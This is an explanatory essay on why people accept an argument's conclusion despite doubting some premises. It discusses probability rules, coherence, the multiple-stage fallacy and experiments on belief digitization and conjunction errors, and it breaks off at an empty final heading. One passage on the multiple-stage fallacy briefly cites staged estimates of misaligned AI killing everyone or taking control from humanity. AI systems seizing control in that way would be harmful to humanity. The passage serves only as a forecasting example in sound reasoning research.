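# Why a plausible overall argument can persuade people who doubt some of its claims

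## What it means to be persuaded while doubting some of the claims

People often accept an argument's conclusion even though they doubt some of the claims that support it, or would doubt them if asked. Psychologists have studied this in reasoning experiments and mock trials. Philosophers have studied the related question of how much these doubts should lower belief in the conclusion. The subject matters more in practice now that AI systems write long explanations for readers who cannot check every line.

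Suppose that a consultant tells a town it must replace its road bridge within ten years. The consultant argues in five steps:

1. The corrosion sensors on the bridge are accurate.
2. Their readings show that corrosion is speeding up.
3. Corrosion will go on speeding up.
4. Within ten years the bridge's strength will therefore fall below the legal limit.
5. Repairing the bridge will cost more than replacing it.

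A resident reads the consultant's paper and doubts step 3, because a few wet winters might explain the recent trend, and step 5, because the paper gives only one price for the repair. She still finishes the paper agreeing that the town must replace the bridge, and she is more sure of it than she was before. Whether she has made a mistake depends on how she dealt with those doubts as she read on.

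Doubting a claim here means having less than full confidence in it. The resident may think step 3 quite likely and still doubt it. *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance* (Areni, 2002) presents a theory of how advertisements persuade. The theory similarly assumes that people regard most of what they read as probable, possible or hard to believe, and seldom as simply true or false.

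### Claims, conclusions and validity

Each of the five steps is a claim, a statement in an argument that a reader can doubt on its own. The conclusion is what the speaker wants the whole argument to establish, here that the town must replace the bridge within ten years. Philosophers usually call the supporting claims premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) does. Real arguments can have tens or hundreds of premises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes how they tend to come in layers, with intermediate conclusions serving as premises for later ones. Step 4 is an intermediate conclusion based on the sensor readings and the forecast, and the case for replacement rests partly on it.

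The meaning of "claim" varies between fields. Areni uses it only for the conclusion and calls the evidence "data". A third kind of statement, the "conditional rule", connects the data to the conclusion, and advertisers often leave it out. One of Areni's examples is a pasta advertisement that gives Australia's unique climate as the reason its durum wheat is among the finest in the world. The rule that climate affects the quality of wheat is missing from the advertisement, so readers have to supply it themselves, and they may do so without asking whether it is true.

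The consultant's argument has a gap of the same sort. All five steps could be true and the town could still close the bridge and send the traffic another way. The argument is therefore not valid as written, because a valid argument's conclusion must be true if all its claims are true. Adding that the town needs a crossing at that spot, and that it ought to choose the cheaper lawful way of keeping one, would make the argument valid. An argument can be valid even if some of its claims are false. Philosophers call a valid argument "sound" if all its claims are also true.

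A reader can therefore object in two ways, by doubting a claim or by doubting that the conclusion follows from the claims. *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning* (1996), a pair of experiments with newspaper and magazine editorials, makes the same distinction. The resident's two doubts are both about whether claims are true, and she has not thought of closing the bridge, which would give her a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows.

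Most everyday arguments also fall short of strict validity. Step 3 is an inductive inference because it makes a forecast from past readings, which can make the forecast more likely but can't guarantee it. Everyone, including the consultant, should therefore have some doubt about step 3. The important questions are how much a reader doubts it and what they do with that doubt.

### Series and parallel arguments

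The consultant's case is a series argument, which means that every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. In a parallel argument, the speaker gives several separate reasons, each of which supports the conclusion on its own. For the same bridge, the consultant might argue that the sensors show dangerous corrosion, that a diver has found cracks in the foundations, and that the deck is too narrow for the new fire engines. Someone who rejects the sensor readings would still have two other reasons to consider.

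The forum post *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series* offers a rule of thumb that arguments in series are together no stronger than the weakest link, while arguments in parallel are together at least as strong as the best of them. The post adds a caveat from an early reader that if somebody offers five examples and two are bad, the bad ones may lower trust in the speaker and so weaken belief in the other three. One commenter objected that a bad argument always reflects on the person who makes it, so no list of arguments is ever truly parallel. This seems too strong, because it applies to reasons that the resident must take on the consultant's word but not to the size of the deck, which she can measure herself.

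Argumentation theorists use a finer division, and Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, lists three structures. In a serial structure, one claim supports a second, which supports the conclusion. In a linked structure, claims support the conclusion jointly, and in a convergent structure they support it separately. In the bridge argument, steps 1 to 4 are serial. Steps 4 and 5 are linked, because replacement is justified only if the bridge is too weak without repairs and repairing it is no cheaper than replacing it. Serial and linked structures are both series arguments, because losing one claim breaks the support, while convergent structures are parallel arguments.

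Real arguments are harder to sort into these categories than the definitions suggest. Yu discusses an example from the philosopher James Freeman, which concludes that someone has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. One can reasonably take these as two separate clues or as a single joint one. The standard tests don't settle such cases. One test sets a claim aside and counts the two as linked if the other then gives the conclusion no support. Yu tries this on an argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. Both claims are false, so neither gives any support on its own, and the test wrongly classes the argument as linked when most readers would see two separate reasons.

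If the resident mistakes the consultant's five steps for five separate reasons, she may feel that three good ones are enough. She would then have judged each claim sensibly and misunderstood only how they fit together.

### Coherence

Coherence is how well claims fit together and support one another, whether or not they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several attempts to define it precisely. The strictest, from A. C. Ewing, requires that the statements be consistent and that each follow logically from the rest, a standard that hardly any everyday set of beliefs could meet. C. I. Lewis required only that each statement become more probable if the others are assumed to be true. By that standard, the consultant's claims fit together quite well, because accelerating corrosion makes a loss of strength more likely,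 and a badly weakened bridge makes an expensive repair more likely.

A rival engineer could tell the town that old sensors drift and begin to read high, so the apparent acceleration is only drift. On this account, real corrosion is slow and a coat of paint will protect the bridge for another thirty years. This is as coherent as the first engineer's account, but the two cannot both be true. Philosophers raise the same point, called the alternative systems objection, against theories that treat coherence as enough to justify a belief. Many defenders of coherence respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as those someone would form by going down to look at the bridge's steel.

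Psychologists use "coherence" to describe a state of mind. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) calls a person's thinking about a question coherent when they strongly hold all the beliefs that go with the conclusion they favour and weakly hold those that go with the one they reject. People reach this state partly by changing their beliefs. Simon and Read treat coherence as neutral, since the same process can lead to a sensible judgement or a biased one. This differs from the coherence of a paper, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader can remain torn after reading a coherent paper or form a coherent view of a muddled one.

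### Four things that may have happened to the doubt

The resident agrees with the conclusion, and steps 3 and 5 are open to doubt. At least four different histories fit that description.

She may never have noticed the problem because she didn't think of the wet winters while she read. In that case, she had no objection to overcome, and would have had doubts only if a neighbour had asked why the trend should continue.

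Her doubt may also have been real and then faded. She frowned at the forecast in step 3 on the second page, but it looked reasonable to her by the time she had more or less made up her mind. That would be fine if she had looked up the weather records in the meantime. But if she learned nothing new about corrosion, her leaning towards the conclusion has changed her view of the evidence for it. This breaks what Simon and Read call the norm of directionality, that reasoning should run from premises to conclusions and not back.

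A reader can also keep a doubt without using it. If asked about step 3, she would still give it perhaps six chances in ten of being true. Yet when she goes on to think about strength, costs and dates, she reasons as though the forecast were settled. *Belief Digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2022) gave its name to this habit of treating a claim as true when reasoning from it, even though one believes it is only probable.

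Finally, she may have kept both doubts but agreed for other good reasons. Perhaps she knows that a state inspector has separately condemned the foundations and ruled out repair. Her doubts about the consultant's forecast and prices then matter little, because the case for a new bridge no longer depends on either. Areni's model allows people to accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument they were given for it. However, the other support must be strong enough by the rules of probability, and the consultant's confident manner would not be.

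A single reader can combine these. The resident's doubt about the forecast might fade, while she still doubts the price but doesn't use that doubt when judging the overall argument. A study that finds people who were persuaded despite doubts therefore has not yet shown whether they reasoned badly.

### What researchers have to measure

Suppose researchers ask the resident one question after she has read the paper, whether she agrees with it. She answers yes in all four cases. To tell the cases apart they must also know what she believes about the separate claims, ideally at two points in time. Taking step 3 as the example:

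| What became of the doubt | Belief in step 3 on first reading | Belief in step 3 after deciding | What else researchers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never noticed the flaw | High | High | Whether step 3 really is weak, and whether she can point to the weakness |
| The doubt faded | Low | High | Whether she learned anything new about corrosion in between |
| She kept the doubt but did not carry it through | Low | Low | How far her doubt should have lowered her belief in the conclusion |
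| She kept the doubt and other support rightly outweighed it | Low | Low | What her other reasons were, and how good they are |

The ratings in the last two rows are identical, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart with a questionnaire about step 3, however often they repeat it. They could take away the other support instead. If the resident had been relying on the inspector's report and learns that it concerned a different bridge, her belief in the conclusion should fall. If she had been treating the forecast as settled, the news should make little difference.

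Researchers also need to know what a reader thought of the conclusion before reading the argument. A resident who has wanted a new bridge for years may agree with the consultant's recommendation to build one without having been persuaded by it.

Holyoak and Simon (1999) use a fuller design in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. They had students decide a legal case with arguments on both sides. Before learning of the case, the students rated each disputed point separately, as a question about some other company, person or policy. They rated the same points again after giving a verdict. One group also rated them when they had only a preliminary leaning, which helps to separate changes that occur while people are deciding from changes that occur afterwards, when they defend their decision. Asking the early questions about a different setting is also useful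 because a direct question about a weak step can itself create doubt.

Holyoak and Simon also tested the students' memory of their first ratings. If memory shifts along with opinion, a simpler study that only asks the resident at the end what she thought on page two will not recover her earlier opinion.

Few studies measure belief in both an argument's separate claims and the argument as a whole. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* is more typical in that it measures no beliefs about the separate claims. Its participants stated their belief in eight political positions, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of an argument for each. In an early exception, *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, Wyer gave 49 undergraduates descriptions of nine invented situations, each about one event and its relation to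 another. The students read each description in two parts, so that Wyer could follow how a change in one belief carried over to the related one. Johnson and colleagues similarly ask people how likely two rival explanations are and then what they would infer from them.

Most of the other evidence covers one part of the table or another. It comes from experiments on probability judgement, ratings of flawed arguments, mock trials, and experiments in which people read stories. More recently, researchers have given people AI explanations to which they deliberately added errors, or had people argue with an AI system and measured whether their opinions changed.

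## What doubts about the parts should do to belief in the whole

How much the resident's doubts should lower her belief in the conclusion depends on how the claims support it. Once she has settled on a probability for each claim, probability theory limits what she can consistently believe about the whole, though it can't establish whether corrosion will keep speeding up.

### Doubts in a series argument

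Suppose a reader thinks each of the consultant's five steps is 80% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, so that learning one is true doesn't change how likely the others are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33. Although each step looks fairly safe, the argument is about twice as likely to contain a false step as to be right throughout.

Steps in a real argument are seldom independent. If corrosion really is speeding up, for example, it is more likely that the bridge will soon be too weak. The general rule for three steps A, B and C is:

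P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If a reader thinks the first of an argument's five steps is 80% likely to be true, and each later step is 95% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 65%. She might still say 80% for every step if asked about each one separately.

Five separate ratings of 80% therefore don't settle the answer, which could be anything from 0 to 80%:

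| How the five steps are related | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step always fails | 0% |
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| Each later step is 95% likely once the earlier ones hold | 65% |
| The steps stand or fall together | 80% |

In the first row, the five 20% chances of failure never overlap, so they add up to 100%. In the last row, a single fault would make every step fail. The whole argument can never be more likely to be right than its least likely step. The range is much narrower when the doubts are small. Five steps at 95% each give the whole argument between a 75% and a 95% chance of being right.

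### True conclusions from false steps

These figures are for the chance that every step is true. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because the town might need a new bridge even if the consultant is wrong about corrosion. For a conclusion C and any claim A:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

The resident gave the forecast in step 3 a 60% chance of being right. Suppose she thinks the conclusion is 90% likely if the forecast is right and 10% likely if it is wrong. Her belief in the conclusion should then be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. If she has also read the state inspector's report condemning the foundations, she may think the conclusion is 85% likely even if the forecast is wrong, and her overall belief should then be 88%. That is only two percentage points lower than if she were certain of the forecast, though she doubts it as much as before.

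A dispute in the philosophy of religion was partly about this rule. Alvin Plantinga argued in 2000 that historical evidence could not make Christian doctrine very probable, because the case depends on a chain of claims, including that God exists, that God would make some revelation to humanity and that Jesus rose from the dead. He gave each claim a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get 0.35. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, replied that this is the probability of only one route to the conclusion, and that we must add the probabilities of the routes on which some claim in the chain is false. This adds much only if those other routes are likely. Swinburne also concedes that some of the claims, such as the resurrection, are part of the conclusion, so every route must include them.

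Swinburne has a better point, which is that the separate probabilities can be very high. If someone takes 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and all are red, it seems reasonable to be 90% sure that the whole batch is red. That belief amounts to a chain of ten forecasts, that the 91st widget is red, then the 92nd and so on, and their probabilities have to average more than 98%. Someone who thought such figures too confident and gave each forecast 90% would be only 35% sure that the whole batch is red.

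Evidence for a late step can also support an earlier one. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, argues that Plantinga confused the probability of God's existence before the historical evidence with its probability afterwards, and that only the second limits the probability of the resurrection. She compares this to someone who has never heard of Croatia getting an email about philosophy from a man there. The recipient had no reason to expect the email, but it makes it likely both that the man exists and that there are Croatians. Similarly, if a diver finds that the bridge's steel has rusted to half its thickness, the resident has reason to believe the conclusion and to trust the sensors. She would be too sceptical if she never revised the doubts she had about the sensors on page one. Swinburne and McGrew both defend the historical case for Christianity, but one can accept their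 points about probability without accepting that case.

### Adding up separate reasons

In a parallel argument, several doubtful reports can together justify a confident belief. Suppose a reader starts out 10% sure that the bridge is unsafe. The sensor company, the diver and a lorry driver who has felt the deck sag each tell her that it is. She has little trust in any of them, but thinks each report is three times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. This factor of three is called the likelihood ratio, and each independent report multiplies her odds by it. Her odds start at 1 to 9 (10%) and rise to 3 to 9 (25%), 9 to 9 (50%) and finally 27 to 9 (75%).

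If the diver and the driver were only repeating what the sensor company had told them, their reports add nothing and her belief should stay at 25%. Or both may have had some evidence of their own but also read the company's report. If each of their reports therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 instead of three, her belief should rise to 43%.

Reports that are independent in this sense can still tend to agree, because the state of the bridge affects them all, but they must have no other link. If the reader already knew whether the bridge was safe, hearing one report should not change what she expects from the next.

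Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used this kind of Bayesian calculation to explain why arguments of the same form can differ so much in strength. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because fifty published studies found no side effects. Both rely on an absence of contrary evidence. But fifty clean studies would be surprising if the drug were harmful, whereas we would expect to have no proof against ghosts whether or not they exist. The likelihood ratio is therefore high for the drug and close to one for ghosts.

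The reader's trust in a source should also change with what the source tells her. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and no better than a coin toss. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the consultant is reliable. The consultant is then three times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. If the consultant says something the resident thought only 10% likely, her belief in it should rise to 25%, while her belief that the consultant is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%. A second, unrelated claim should then affect her less. If she had thought it 50% likely, her belief in it should rise to 58%, rather than the 75% it would have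 reached if she had heard that claim first.

Collins and colleagues found that people do revise their trust in this way. In their experiments, unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered participants' opinion of the person making them. So bad examples in a list can weaken the good ones when one person vouches for them all. In a second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, distrust can be strong enough that a used-car dealer's praise for one car becomes a reason to prefer the other.

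### Whether coherence is a sign of truth

C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for why agreement makes doubtful claims more believable. If unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, they are probably telling the truth, because a false witness could have told many other stories. Lewis thought this required each witness to have at least a little credibility to begin with. Another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, argued that independent agreement was enough even if the witnesses had no initial credibility.

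On the usual definition of independence, Lewis was right. A worthless report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by one, and a hundred such reports leave the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved versions of this result, according to Olsson's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The proof depends on modelling belief with probabilities, and Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that its lessons for what people should believe are more limited than philosophers have supposed. The result does fit the bridge case well, since a resident who thought the consultant was guessing at every step should not be reassured by agreement among the guesses.

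Adding a claim to a set can also make the set more coherent but less likely to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. The two statements fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. Yet on the same evidence, all three statements cannot be more likely to be true together than the first two. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield concluded from this kind of case that a more coherent set of beliefs need not be more likely to be true. Bovens and Olsson objected that Rick's report is new evidence, and that the larger set can be more probable once we count it.

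It therefore matters whether evidence supports the detail that makes an argument fit together. Suppose the consultant adds that corrosion sped up because the council switched to a harsher road salt. The whole account may become more probable if the council's records confirm the switch. If the consultant is only guessing, the detail is another claim that could be false, though many people would find the fuller account more likely.

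Even when sources are independent and partly credible, no formula for coherence can be a reliable guide to truth in every case. In 2003, Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of three-statement sets in which one set is more likely to be true when the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely when they are fairly reliable. A formula based only on how well the statements fit together must rank the two sets the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. Olsson proved a similar result for the simplest case, two witnesses who say the same thing.

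Coherence can still be a sign of truth more often than not. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, used a computer to generate random sets of two to seven statements and tested how well four measures of coherence could tell the sets in which every statement was true from the rest. The measures had modest success, with average scores roughly between 0.56 and 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In every simulated case, a true piece of evidence supported each statement. Hartmann and Trpin required this because false stories, such as fairy tales, can also be coherent.

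The coherence of the consultant's paper does little to support its claims, because one person chose all five and made them fit. It would be much stronger evidence if a sensor engineer, a climate scientist and a builder had each written a step without seeing the others' work.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A reader who has learned to multiply her doubts can make the opposite mistake and reject a conclusion that is quite likely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

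The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case in 2016 to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. The main error, in his view, is to judge the later stages by what one believes now, rather than by what one would believe if the earlier stages had already happened. A Trump who had won the early contests would plainly be a stronger candidate than the Trump of August 2015. People may also forget other ways to reach the outcome. And because people avoid giving very high or very low probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages.

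This last effect is easy to underestimate. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, considers a statement that is 90% likely and splits it into 24 steps. Someone who gives each step 95% and multiplies will get only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each step about 99.6%, which sounds overconfident.

Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each of his figures already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he could see only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have happened, but he thought the method was good in general. To estimate how many people will become customers, businesses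 routinely multiply the rates for each step along the way, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate.

In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter gave a good example of the difficulty Kaufman had conceded. The commenter estimated that Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, it would likely be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later steps more likely too. Other commenters were less impressed by the supposed fallacy. One saw no particular evidence that it was common and worried more about overconfidence based on simple models. Another said that a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled its top forecasters breaking questions into stages all the time.

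Neither side had more than a few cases as evidence. Trump's success alone proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. The multiplication rule is correct either way, but readers can check whether every stage is necessary and whether each estimate assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

The second check is hard to carry out, as a later dispute shows. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk that misaligned AI will kill everyone or take control from humanity. He divided the danger into five stages, gave them chances of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80% of going badly, and reached a total of 2.6%. He knew about the fallacy, said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone badly, and pointed out that "errors are possible in both directions". Max Harms, an alignment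 researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that someone can say they have made that assumption without having updated their estimates far enough. Harms also thought the list left out some routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing control to AI systems without any takeover. If the three middle figures were each 50%, the total would be 9%, more than three times as high.

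### The mirror-image error

Lists of alternatives can make an event look too likely in the same way. Suppose the consultant names ten ways the old bridge could fail, no two of which could happen together. If each has a 1% chance, the total is 10%. A reader who gives each 5% to be cautious will arrive at 50%. Kaufman describes someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, but also puts war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the separate figures imply that the chance of war is above 50%.

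Harms gives an example in which each stage is a year. If one knows nothing about a particular year, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI that year may seem a reasonable guess. Over a hundred years, that guess implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

The two errors are related, because everything that must go right for a plan to succeed is also something that could go wrong. If a reader pulls every probability towards 50%, success will look too unlikely and failure too likely. The error with alternatives may be harder to catch, because people seldom add up the probabilities. A speaker who says there are many ways for something to happen can make it seem very likely without giving a probability for any of them.

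### When persuasion despite doubt is a mistake

Accepting a conclusion while doubting some of the claims behind it is a mistake only if the conclusion needs all of those claims to be true, or if the reader treats reasons as independent when they share a source. Even when the conclusion needs every claim, accepting it may not be a mistake if the doubts overlap enough, meaning that the claims would tend to be true or false together. Overrating a single piece of evidence is a separate mistake, made in judging that evidence.

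Researchers can ask people how likely the conclusion would be if a claim they doubt were wrong. Suppose the resident is 60% sure of the forecast and 85% sure of the conclusion, and thinks the conclusion 90% likely if the forecast is right. To be consistent, she must think the conclusion about 78% likely even if the forecast is wrong. If she says 10%, she has not lowered her belief in the conclusion enough to reflect her doubt about the forecast. If she says 80% and can point to the inspector's report, she has done nothing wrong. Multiplying her ratings of the five steps would be a much worse test, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the town has no other reason to replace the bridge.

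With a parallel argument, researchers can tell readers that all three reports came from the sensor company. A reader who was 75% sure because she thought the reports were independent should then drop to 25%.

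## Experiments on reasoning from uncertain steps

In eight studies, Johnson and colleagues found evidence of belief digitization, the habit of reasoning from a doubtful claim as though it were true. They gave participants two explanations of the same facts, one more plausible than the other. Participants agreed that the less plausible explanation could be right but ignored it when predicting something that depended on which explanation was true.

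### Snails in a lake

Some of these results first appeared in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015). In one task, participants read that Crescent Lake had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails make a lake lose both, scuta snails only the sculpin, and aspera snails only the crayfish. The lake might therefore have juga snails, or it might have both scuta and aspera snails. On average, participants gave the juga explanation a 66% probability and the scuta and aspera explanation 34%.

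On the next page they estimated the chance that bacteria were also spreading in the lake. They knew whether this happened "usually" or "occasionally" under each explanation, and the researchers varied the two words:

| Bacteria spread with juga snails | Bacteria spread with the other two species | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | Occasionally | 60.2% |
| Usually | Occasionally | 70.6% |
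| Occasionally | Usually | 59.3% |

These averages combine the lake problem with two similar ones. They leave out participants who favoured the more complicated explanation in any of the three, though including them gave similar results.

Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for juga snails raised the estimates by ten points. The same change for the other two species did not raise the estimates at all, although it should have raised them by about five points, because participants had judged that explanation about half as likely.

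An effect of five points is easy to miss when individual answers vary as widely as these did. The researchers therefore also compared each participant's predictions with what that person's own probabilities implied. The results were 1.4 times as likely if people underused the second explanation as if they didn't, which is weak evidence. In a later version, the researchers told participants outright that the lake had a 65% chance of having one kind of snail and a 35% chance of having another. The corresponding figure was nearly 800, which is much stronger evidence.

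Participants did better when the researchers also explained the words as "about 20% of the time" and "about 80% of the time". The right answers are then 20% for the first row of the table and 41% for the third. Participants gave 34% and 48%, so they did use the less likely explanation, though not quite enough. They may have treated the problem as arithmetic once they had all the numbers. Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, raises another possibility, that people saw little difference between "usually" and "occasionally" until they were given the numbers. The first row of the table supports this, since 60% is a strange estimate for something that happens only occasionally under either explanation. Vague wording may therefore account for part of the effect.

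### Whose drawing is it?

The snail task follows a design that Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross used in 1994 to study how people reason about categories. Participants saw drawings by several children and then heard about a new triangle. Bob had drawn three of the five triangles, so nearly everyone said the new one was probably his, with about 60% confidence. When they then guessed its colour, they considered only the colours in Bob's drawings.

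One weakness of early evidence of this kind was that researchers inferred people had ignored something when they found no difference between two conditions. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced problems in which a single answer shows how many categories a person has used. Murphy, Chen and Ross used the same method in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*. In one of their displays, Federico has drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. Four of Federico's squares are one colour and three are another, but the second colour is more common when Cyrus's squares are counted too. Someone who thinks only about Federico will guess that a new square is the first colour, and someone who considers both boys will guess the second.

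Participants chose the answer that took both children into account about a third of the time. Some of those choices were accidental, and Murphy and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of answers really combined the possibilities. Digitization, or reasoning from one possibility alone, is therefore common but not universal. It was no less common when two children were equally likely to have made the drawing. Participants put the chance that their chosen child had made it at about 50%, but just over half of their guesses relied on that child alone. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of 16 participants favoured the upper child.

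Asking participants to write down a probability for every child, instead of only the most likely one, raised the share of answers that used both from 34% to 69%. Telling them the probabilities did not help. Murphy and colleagues think that people keep the second possibility in mind if they worked out its probability themselves. This does not fit well with the snail task, where participants wrote down probabilities for both explanations and then ignored one. The drawings may be easier because people can count the squares in front of them instead of calculating with probabilities.

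### Share prices

Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, tried the same design with financial forecasts. Participants read that analysts gave a foreign government a 70% chance of increasing public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. They also read whether US share prices were likely to rise in each case, and then forecast the value of a share index three months ahead.

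When a rise was unlikely whether or not the government cut spending, participants forecast an average gain of 0.33%. When a rise was likely if the government cut spending, they forecast 0.37%. Johnson and Hill calculate that the second forecast should have been about 1.75%, so participants had given almost no weight to the 30% chance of a cut.

Someone asked for a forecast might reasonably give the single most likely value, which would justify ignoring the spending cut. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have had to read the question that way to produce their results. Another of their experiments avoids the problem because participants gave the probability that prices would rise. They gave the less likely policy about a 17% chance. Learning that this policy would probably raise prices increased their average estimate only from 29% to 30%, although their other answers implied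 it should have risen to 38%.

People who said they had more investing experience did no better. But all the participants were laypeople recruited online, so professional investors might behave differently.

### When an extra claim makes a story more likely

In these experiments, people gave too little weight to doubts they had already expressed. People can also find an account more believable after someone adds a claim to it, as in the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about a woman called Linda who resembles a typical feminist, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

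The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether experts make this error when forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations, also in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The longer scenario can't be more likely, because every future that fits it also fits the shorter one.

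A second experiment shows how much the link between the claims matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Of these students, 58% thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When they changed the question so that the man over 55 was a different person, Mr G., the two facts were no longer connected, and the error rate fell to 29%.

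Critics object that participants may not be answering the question the researchers meant to ask. Someone comparing the two statements about Mr F. may take the shorter one to mean that he had a heart attack and is not over 55. Or they may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and a scenario with a good explanation really is more plausible. The forecasters could not have made the first mistake, since none of them saw both versions. But the second group may have been better informed, because their version mentioned an invasion of Poland, a route to a diplomatic crisis that the first group may not have thought of. In that case, no individual forecaster need have been inconsistent.

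Tversky and Kahneman's other experiments answer much of this objection. In one, they asked students for percentages of the men in the survey, which leaves little room for a different meaning of "probable". Of 147 students, 65% still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. In another, they offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one comes up whenever the longer one does, but the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one.

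The critics are right that the form of the question matters a great deal. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate in the heart-attack problem fell from 65% to 25%. So people can often see that one group includes the other if the question helps them picture it. A consultant's report rarely gives readers that help. A resident who reads that harsher road salt sped up the corrosion is likely to ask whether salt would explain the trend, and may not notice that she has accepted another doubtful claim.

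### Overestimating a chain of likely events

People also overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen when no story connects them. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by having people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series by the probability of its parts, which made them too confident that every event would happen and not confident enough that at least one would. For example, seven draws that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 48% chance of all succeeding, but someone whose estimate stays close to 90% will prefer that gamble to a coin toss.

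Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance that two events will both happen. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes until they had a fair idea of what each contained. On average, they overestimated the probabilities of single draws by three or four percentage points, and those of pairs of draws from two boxes by 18 points. More practice with the boxes made them better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but their average overestimate for pairs was still 17 points. In a second experiment, the researchers reduced the overestimate by giving people memory aids for the single probabilities.

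Most of the students seem to have roughly averaged the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If a marble from one box has a 50% chance of being solid and a marble from another has an 80% chance, the chance that both are solid is 40%. Nilsson and colleagues' averaging formula gives 56%. They also tested whether such errors are only random noise in people's estimates. If so, students who gave less consistent answers should have made the conjunction error more often, but they did not.

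Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared events with and without causal links and concluded that people use different strategies to judge the two kinds.

### What this would do to the bridge argument

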